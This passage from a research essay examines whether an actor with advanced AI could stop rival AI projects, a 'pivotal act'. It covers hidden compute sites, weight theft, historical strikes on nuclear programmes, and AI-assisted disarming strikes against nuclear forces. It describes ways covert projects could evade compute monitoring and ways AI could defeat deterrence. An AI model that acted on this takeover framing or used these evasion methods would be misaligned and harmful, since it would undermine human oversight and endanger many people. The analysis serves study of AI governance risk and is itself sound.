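A project can also rent computing power instead of owning chips. The data centre and its owner may then be well known, while the dangerous work looks like any other customer's. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely, which American rules generally permit. To find such a project, an actor needs the cloud company's records or some way to tell what the chips are calculating. It must then stop that customer without destroying the computers that other customers use.

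Copying is even harder to trace. A model's trained parameters are stored as data, and at one or two bytes each, a trillion of them take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A thief still has to break in, but few companies could keep out the most capable attackers, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes as state organisations with more than a thousand staff. Anyone can download an open-weight model without breaking in. Either way, the new owner avoids the long training run, which would have shown up in electricity use, and needs only enough chips to run the model or train it further. The draft treaty by MIRI researchers that Koopmanschap and Barten examine accounts for this by banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations but limiting further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup>. About 29 H100s could reach the lower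 limit in 100 days.

### The shrinking threshold

The less computing a dangerous AI takes, the smaller the projects an actor has to find. Anthropic gave outsiders a better idea of how much computing is needed in December 2026, when its chief science officer responded to a proposal from OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a curve of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Outsiders had generally assumed that training these models took more computing than that.

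An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. A site with that many chips would draw well over the 10-megawatt limit. But the computing needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today would need *C*<sub>0</sub> / 6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

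| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 | Less than the 10 megawatts at which detection is reliable |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 134 | Air-conditioning units on a container or two |

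Better chips shrink the site further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so the electricity needed for a given capability would fall nearly tenfold every year.

A project with 134 chips could also split them among nine sites with at most 16 chips each. The MIRI draft would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* identifies training on scattered small clusters as a gap in the draft. The draft counts networked chips together, so the nine sites would break the rule, but an inspector who visited one would see nothing wrong without discovering its connection to the others. Network traffic between the sites might reveal the connection, although newer training methods need less traffic.

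The last rows of the table are doubtful because the formula cannot hold for long. After ten years, it would have a single H100 reproducing a 2026 Claude model in a little over an hour. The rate is uncertain even over three years. If it is threefold a year, the project would still need about 1,070 H100s after three years, and if it is tenfold, the project would need 29. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

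The starting point may also be wrong. Nobody has shown that a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations can destroy the world. The disclosure covers most Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that one of the strongest, Fable 5.0, might have taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If a dangerous AI first becomes possible at 10<sup>28</sup>, then at the sixfold rate the requirement would take about two and a half years to fall to today's 10<sup>26</sup>, and three more to fall to a container or two.

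A hidden group has to discover more efficient training methods, steal them or wait until somebody publishes them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so even well-funded companies may not have all of its methods. The figure for a training run also leaves out much of what a new project would have to pay for, such as experiments and failed attempts. The 134 chips could run only a modest number of copies of the finished model. If a dangerous AI needs millions of copies to do any harm, its owners would have to find far more computing power, which would make them visible again unless they stole it or rented it under false names.

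These objections affect the timing of the trend more than its direction. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One of these, Plan A, would have made new algorithms public on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another participant concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A assumed, so its pause could not last as long. Lowering the legal threshold would help only temporarily. Anthropic now recommends that governments regulate large developers' models from 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, but if methods become six times more efficient each year, they would make up that difference in about 15 months.

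Controlling the supply of new chips would stay effective longer. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips already in circulation. An actor without that control would have to search a growing number of buildings for smaller and smaller sites.

### What better thinking adds to the search

Much of that search consists of comparing weak clues, and a very capable AI should be good at it. Suppose 20 hidden sites sit among a million ordinary buildings. A test based on electricity records flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the other buildings. On average it produces 18 real finds and 10,000 false alarms, far too many to investigate quickly. The AI could then add two equally good tests, one based on cooling equipment and one on where chip engineers go to work, and keep only the buildings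 that at least two of the three tests flag. If the tests err independently, the list shrinks to about 19 hidden sites and 300 ordinary buildings.

That is a large improvement, and people could achieve it too with enough time, but an AI could repeat the work for the whole world every day, using hundreds of clues instead of three. It could read every intercepted message in every language and notice that a shell company's electricity contract matches a delivery of pumps two provinces away. If it could break old encryption, it could also search years of recorded traffic. But the list would still contain all 20 sites only 57% of the time, and even that figure optimistically assumes that the three tests miss sites independently. A group that runs its own generator in a remote building, with staff who never go home, could evade all three at once.

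Bayes' rule makes the limit of this clearer. The odds that a building hides a project equal the odds before the search multiplied by a factor for each clue:

odds after = odds before × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>*n*</sub>

Each *r* is the probability of seeing that clue if the building hides a project, divided by the probability of seeing it if it doesn't. A better mind can estimate these factors more accurately and think of clues that others overlook. But if nobody recorded a signal, such as a conversation in a room without a microphone, its factor is 1 and the odds stay the same however good the mind is.

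A superior AI could still improve what gets recorded by working out where to point the satellites, breaking into more computers and helping to recruit informants. But these methods need access to particular places and people, and recruiting someone inside a closed group can take years. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also flood the world with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

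The hiders will also have AI, which they could use to forge invoices, design unremarkable buildings or create hundreds of decoys. A hidden group with a much weaker AI might fail at this, but a rival state whose AI is only slightly behind could probably make many of the searcher's clues unreliable.

The few companies at the frontier are currently easy to find because they publish their models and advertise their data centres. Epoch AI calculates that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An actor would know whose systems to search, but would still have to learn where these companies keep their backups and unreleased models.

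Smaller projects are a different problem, because the actor doesn't know how many there are or what they are called. Today it could start with the world's data centres above 10 megawatts, which number between 335 and 1,325 according to a 2023 estimate used by Koopmanschap and Barten. If 100 H100s were enough for a dangerous project, the actor would have to consider between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, plus any building with room for a container, and it could never be sure its list was complete. An actor that wants to stop every project therefore has a reason to move early, while a dangerous one still needs a large site, even though the actor's own AI will be weaker then than it would be later.

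## Past attempts to stop rival weapons programmes

Nuclear history is the best guide to what happens after an attacker finds a rival's project. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that countries have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. The attacker was usually much stronger than its target, but many of the attacks delayed the target's programme by only months. Some of the longest delays came where the winning side could send its own people in.

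### Programmes with one vital plant

Germany's wartime reactor designers relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The Allies could not land an army there, but they knew the plant in detail because its chief engineer had escaped to Britain.

British commandos failed to reach the heavy water plant at Vemork, Norway, in November 1942. The following February, Norwegian saboteurs blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans repaired them within months. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which Fuhrmann says set production back another few months. When Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in early 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies needed four operations over 15 months to deal with one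 factory whose location they had always known. It's unclear how much this delayed a German bomb, since Germany never got a reactor working and had already given the project low priority.

In June 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, in a single raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had a much better air force than Iraq and, though it has never confirmed this, nuclear weapons. Its skill in the air mattered, because Iranian jets had attacked the same reactor in September 1980 and caused only minor damage.

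Scholars disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts it, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme was very inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

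*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli think tank INSS, takes a more favourable view of the raid, arguing that later events delayed the Iraqi programme for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. That is true, but the main later event was the 1991 Gulf War, which Israel could not have planned on in 1981. The verdict also depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The raid probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer if Iraq would have left the reactor under international inspection, but it gained time if Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium in secret.

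The clearest success was in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed al Kibar, a reactor that North Korea was helping to build and that had not yet started up. Israel had photographs from inside the building and again had only one target. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and has made no known attempt to rebuild. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so nobody can tell how long the raid alone would have held Syria back. INSS warns that Israel's enemies have since learned from both raids and made their programmes harder to attack.

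### Bombs and inspectors in Iraq

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies controlled the air over Iraq but didn't know about most of its nuclear sites. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Some bombs did heavy damage, but many missed. Fuhrmann notes that some facilities escaped partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. The uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived the war largely intact, and the US Navy didn't hit it with cruise missiles until January 1993.

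Inspectors achieved much more. The ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to open its sites to the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose teams removed its bomb-usable uranium and demolished important buildings. Iraq obstructed them, and they left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. The bombing seems to have hit only one site relevant to the nuclear programme. Inspectors did not return until November 2002 and had to leave again shortly before the invasion of March 2003. Afterwards the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that his ability to restart it had declined since.

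This result took the defeat of Iraq's army, severe trade sanctions and years of air patrols over much of the country. The United States still did not believe that the weapons programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003 partly to remove them. Braut-Hegghammer later wrote in an opinion piece that the air strikes were largely ineffectual, containment crumbled and regime change proved disastrous. An actor that stops a rival's programme but cannot confirm that it has stopped may go on to fight an unnecessary war.

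### Stuxnet and the 2015 agreement

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for a pivotal act by hacking. The United States and Israel reportedly spent years preparing this computer worm to attack a single plant, Iran's enrichment facility at Natanz. Its makers knew exactly which equipment and software the plant used, and they got the worm onto a network with no internet connection. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, around a tenth of the plant's total. Iran replaced them and went on to install thousands more. Obama administration officials believed the attack had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but other estimates are lower, some of them close to zero.

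Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers achieved a comparable delay without an attack. Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. The Obama administration estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

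### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran. The United States joined it, using bunker-busting bombs that no other country has. The two countries controlled the air, and they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working.

Early estimates of the delay differed widely. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that an initial American assessment put it at only "a few months". The White House called the report of that assessment "flat-out wrong", and in July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that before the strikes, US intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that afterwards they had settled on nine months to a year. By these estimates,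 the strikes added three to nine months.

These estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, which it denies wanting to do. If it had started at full speed right after the strikes, the nine months to a year would have run out by June 2026. Most leading AI developers are already working as fast as they can, so an actor that set them back by a year could count on only that year.

The strikes did not remove Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60% purity, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) explains that most of it is in gas cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without large vehicles if they could get into the tunnels. Nobody outside Iran is sure where it all is. The IAEA believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan.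 The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may still be buried there, with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz.

The attack also reduced what the attackers knew about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day instead. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

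On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of several stated aims. The United States concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, while Israel also hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing facility. After two months, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. The former intelligence analyst Eric Brewer told Slattery and colleagues that the uranium was probably in sites too deep for American munitions to penetrate. American officials considered sending in ground forces to retrieve it.

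The setback may be larger than this estimate suggests. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks this has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The loss of air defences also leaves Iran more exposed if it tries. But in June 2026 Western officials judged the risk of a secret Iranian weapons effort to be higher than before the first strikes, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* relays. Both views can be right, because the attacks may have reduced Iran's ability to build a bomb while giving it more reason to try. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said on television in October 2025 that he would support building one if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear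 Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*.

The war has harmed the stronger side. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran did choke off traffic there, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. By late August Iran was still disrupting the strait, and the war was draining American military stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that US intelligence analysts did not expect further strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position. On 4 December, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* reported that Israeli leaders wanted to consider another attack before Iran could rebuild its missiles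 and air defences, while Washington preferred to wait for sanctions to work.

### What the statistical studies found

Two studies have looked for patterns across all the cases. One of them, Fuhrmann and Kreps' *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), examines when countries attack, using every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Countries were more likely to attack when they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the strongest predictors of an attack. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis of this factor with the original data and code, and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate of 2.845, with a standard error of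 1.006.

Individual cases fit the finding about deterrence less well. In his own survey, Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007, President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor. He thought the air force could destroy it easily, but he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning.

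*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the critical targets were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

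The 16 attacks are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Fuhrmann's survey, which covers nearly the same period, describes attacks on the programmes of only four non-nuclear states: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Countries also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the average result probably overstates what an attacker could do to a programme picked at random. An actor trying to stop every rival AI project would have to stop the hard ones too.

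### Margins left unused

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Its weapons were far more powerful than any the Soviet Union had, but it had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. American planners did not know where most Soviet nuclear plants were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

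The United States tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting control by agreement. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous atomic work worldwide, with inspections and with punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused. To impose such a system, the United States would probably have had to defeat and occupy the largest country in the world just after bringing its own soldiers home.

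China in the early 1960s was a much weaker opponent. American income per head was at least ten times China's, and the United States had long-range missiles and thousands of nuclear weapons. According to one adviser, President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In conversation he imagined sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that administration officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, asked the Soviet Union to join in and discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government.

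Several things held the Americans back from attacking China's nuclear plants. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not want to take part. American intelligence was poor, although spy planes and satellites had photographed some plants. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and were surprised when the test of 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. An attack on the plutonium facilities might therefore have missed the material used in the bomb. President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, also faced an election that autumn and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

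The government had also become less sure that preventing a Chinese bomb was worth a war. In late 1963 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that the bomb would not threaten major American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He expected heavy political damage from acting without Moscow and recommended no change of policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received Johnson's study well, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still attracted to using force.

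A developer convinced that a rival's AI would kill everyone might accept consequences that Kennedy and Johnson did not. But the people who control its weapons, factories and electricity would need to be convinced too. Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb did not settle the question of what to do about it, even within his own government.

### Margin and delay

The cases differ much more in the delay achieved than in whether the attacker was stronger.

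| Method | Case | The stronger side's margin | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and sabotage | Vemork, 1943–44 | Inside knowledge of the plant, strong air power, no army within reach | A few months for the bombing |
| | Osirak, 1981 | Much better air force, one known target | Disputed, from none to several years |
| | Syria, 2007 | Much better air force, one known target | No known revival, though civil war followed |
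| | Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Detailed knowledge of one plant, two states' cyber forces | Almost none to two years |
| | Iran, June 2025 | Control of the air, unique bombs | 3 to 9 months by US intelligence, 1 to 2 years by the Pentagon |
| | Iran, from February 2026 | The same, in a much larger campaign | No further change by May 2026 |
| Inspection | Iraq, 1991–98 | Victory in war, sanctions, access to sites | No revival by 2003 |
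| | Iran, 2016–19 | Sanctions, then an agreement | 9 to 10 months added to the time for bomb material |
| Occupation | Germany, 1945 | Total victory | No weapons programme since |
| None used | Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Nuclear monopoly, few bombs | None |
| | China, 1961–64 | Vast lead in wealth and weapons | None |

A larger margin did not reliably produce a longer delay. The United States and Israel were stronger against Iran in 2026 than the Allies had been in Norway in 1943, but they had a harder target. Iran had many sites, had buried the most important ones and already had enriched uranium. Syria, by contrast, had one unfinished building that depended on North Korean help.

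Inspection and occupation could stop a programme for longer than air strikes because people on the ground could look for what the attackers had missed and check that work had not resumed. They are hard to compare fairly with air strikes, since a country that has lost a war or signed an agreement has already given up much of its ability or wish to resist. Germany also gained American protection, which removed much of its reason to want a bomb. An actor with millions of capable AI copies could staff an inspection system cheaply and read every document it obtained, but it would still have to gain access to the sites.

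A large margin isn't always necessary. Iraq had no great advantage over Iran when it repeatedly bombed the unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. West Germany, whose companies had begun the project, later declined to revive it, and the plant did not deliver electricity until 2011, with Russian help. The raids were not the only cause of the delay, because the German builders had already left after Iran's 1979 revolution. But a country whose project depends on foreign suppliers is vulnerable even to an attacker of about equal strength.

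### From uranium to chips

Each past attacker tried to delay one country's nuclear programme, and no country has ever tried to stop all the others at once. A delay could be useful even if the target later built a bomb, and the United States coexisted with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and China. Under the premises behind a pivotal act, a single rival AI that isn't stopped could destroy the world. The leading AI projects belong mostly to the United States and China, which can respond to an attack with nuclear weapons.

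An AI project would also be harder to set back than a nuclear programme because software can be copied. Iran needs working enrichment plants to replace lost uranium, but an AI developer with one surviving copy of a model can make as many more as its remaining computers can hold. Killing scientists may have damaged Iran's ability to build a bomb, because some of their skill was never written down. Killing researchers would probably do less lasting damage to an AI project whose models can already do much of the research.

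A broad attack would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the dangerous project, because hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses use the same kinds of chips as AI developers, often in the same data centres. Their governments would have good reason to retaliate and to rebuild. Osirak and Bushehr were also officially civilian projects, but few people depended on them. Iraq's response to Osirak suggests that an attack could also turn a commercial AI project into a secret military one with ten times the budget.

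The nuclear comparison is most encouraging for an attacker when applied to chip production. Uranium ore is common, and many countries can build centrifuges, but nearly all of the most advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, much as Germany's reactor designers depended on Vemork. Replacing either company would probably take years.

Cutting off the supply of chips would still constrain rivals less than it seems. Iraq turned to enriching uranium after it lost its reactor, and AI developers could turn to older chips and more efficient training methods. They would also keep the chips they already had. To deal with those, an actor would need something like the access inspectors had in Iraq, in every country with a serious AI project.

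## Nuclear retaliation for attacks on state AI programmes

None of the countries whose nuclear programmes have been attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China can, because each has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. An actor that wants to stop an AI project protected by such a force could destroy or block the weapons, deter their owner from using them, accept the damage, or act in a way that won't provoke nuclear retaliation.

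Destroying or blocking the nuclear weapons takes by far the largest margin, and people who write about AI and nuclear deterrence mostly argue about whether AI could provide that margin. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that countries will take large risks to keep their ability to strike back if AI threatens it, regardless of who is winning.

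### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A strike that destroys 99% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's in 2025, leaves six. Each could destroy the centre of a large city. Even if the attacker's defences stopped nine warheads out of ten, at least one of the six would get through almost half the time. The table assumes that each warhead survives the strike, and gets past the defences, independently of the others.

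| Share of warheads destroyed | Average number left out of 600 | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets past a 90% effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero | 0.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% | 94% |

In reality many warheads share a submarine and survive or sink together. Suppose the target has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%. The attacker must also destroy every mobile launcher and silo within minutes. If it has a 90% chance of destroying all the launchers and a 90% chance of destroying all the silos, its overall chance falls to 66%. One missed submarine could ruin the attacker, since it might carry as many as 200 warheads, a figure Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave in a March 2026 interview on the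 80,000 Hours podcast.

Experts disagree about the value of a strike that destroys most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation" instead, on the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty.

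*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike pays:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of going ahead. If *I* is negligible, an attacker with an 81% chance of success needs a prize worth about 23% of *D*. At 50% the prize must equal *D*, and at 10% it must be nine times as large.

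The formula includes no loss from waiting. An actor that expects a rival's AI to kill everyone would add an expected loss *W*, which changes the numerator to *I* + (1 − *π*)*D* − *W*. If *W* is large enough, striking is better than waiting even if the strike wins nothing, so the actor might accept a nuclear reply that would deter any ordinary government. The margin an actor needs therefore depends partly on how sure it is that waiting is fatal, and it could be wrong about that. A failed strike might also leave the rival's AI project running, and the actor would then face both the nuclear reply and the loss it had tried to avoid.

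The same paper holds that an AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. But this assumes that the winner could prevent nuclear retaliation, which is the point in dispute. A country that loses the race but still has nuclear-armed submarines at sea can retaliate unless the winner's AI has found a way to stop them.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

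Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and adds a lot of noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided without noticing each other. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles.

An AI could look for submarines by combining weak clues from sonar, from the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and from the faint surface wakes that satellite radar can sometimes detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines dense constellations of these radar satellites, along with underwater drones that would keep following any submarine the satellites found. Other satellites would fire laser pulses into the sea, which Pimpale thinks could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres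 of the surface in clear weather.

The laser figure looks optimistic. Blue-green light loses roughly 2% of its strength per metre in the clearest ocean water. After 200 metres down and 200 metres back, about 0.03% is left, before allowing for the light a dark hull absorbs. If the loss is 10% per metre, practically nothing comes back. Better software can't recover light the sea has absorbed, though it can pick a faint signal out of noise.

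The submarines' owners can also respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own navies can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years.

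The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose research Winter-Levy also cites, think the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even then, the Americans could not have destroyed all the Soviet submarines at once.

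Mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, look like an easier target for AI. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives a rival plenty of pictures for training image-recognition software. More frequent sightings greatly shrink the area where a launcher could be. Half an hour after a sighting, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres, compared with about 310 after ten minutes. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so it needs far fewer of them if the sighting is recent.

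Countermeasures to tracking are cheap. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker must search. The launcher's owner can also hang netting over roads, build decoys, or shoot down satellites during a crisis and move launchers through the resulting gap in coverage. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) stresses that an attacker would have to track all of a country's launchers throughout the attack, and that even a low chance of one weapon surviving might deter it from trying.

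Silos don't move, so an attacker mainly needs accuracy to destroy them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they repeated the warning 17 years later. They argue that weapons have become more accurate and hiding places easier to see into. Pimpale, drawing on their 2017 research, suggests that missiles may eventually miss by only a few metres. Attackers could then use much smaller warheads, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the moral taboo against a first strike. But many nuclear states plan to launch as soon as their sensors detect an attack, so the silos could be empty when the warheads arrive. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away would leave these states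 about ten minutes to launch.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence would let an attacker succeed with a less thorough first strike. A defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, work out which objects are real warheads and hit them. Winter-Levy estimates that one American system under discussion would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That system might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

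Pimpale expects AI to change these economics. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses a spending contest, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI. A country could then protect itself against the few missiles that survived its own first strike.

The example requires a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts about a tenfold fall for military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where the direct cost of products and launches makes up 31% to 51% of spending. If AI made all their research, engineering and administration free, their total costs would fall only twofold to threefold. The rest would have to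 come from cheaper production. Pimpale gives some evidence that this is possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. If one in a hundred is within reach when a missile takes off, the owner needs a hundred interceptors for each missile in a large salvo. At $100,000 each, that comes to $10 million per missile. A rival can add cheap decoys, or avoid the interceptors with a weapon like Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. AI may get better at recognising decoys, but it would need data on what they look like, and rivals can make that data misleading by disguising their decoys during missile tests.

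### Blocking the order to fire

An attacker might also try to stop its opponent from ordering retaliation. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, radio networks and airborne command posts. AI could help locate mobile command posts, but it would do little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

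Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but thinks flaws found by AI could be used to delay or confuse them. A delay might give the attacker time to destroy more weapons. But the attacker can't rehearse on the real network, since the opponent might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. It has to practise on a model of the network, and the network's details are among the opponent's best-kept secrets.

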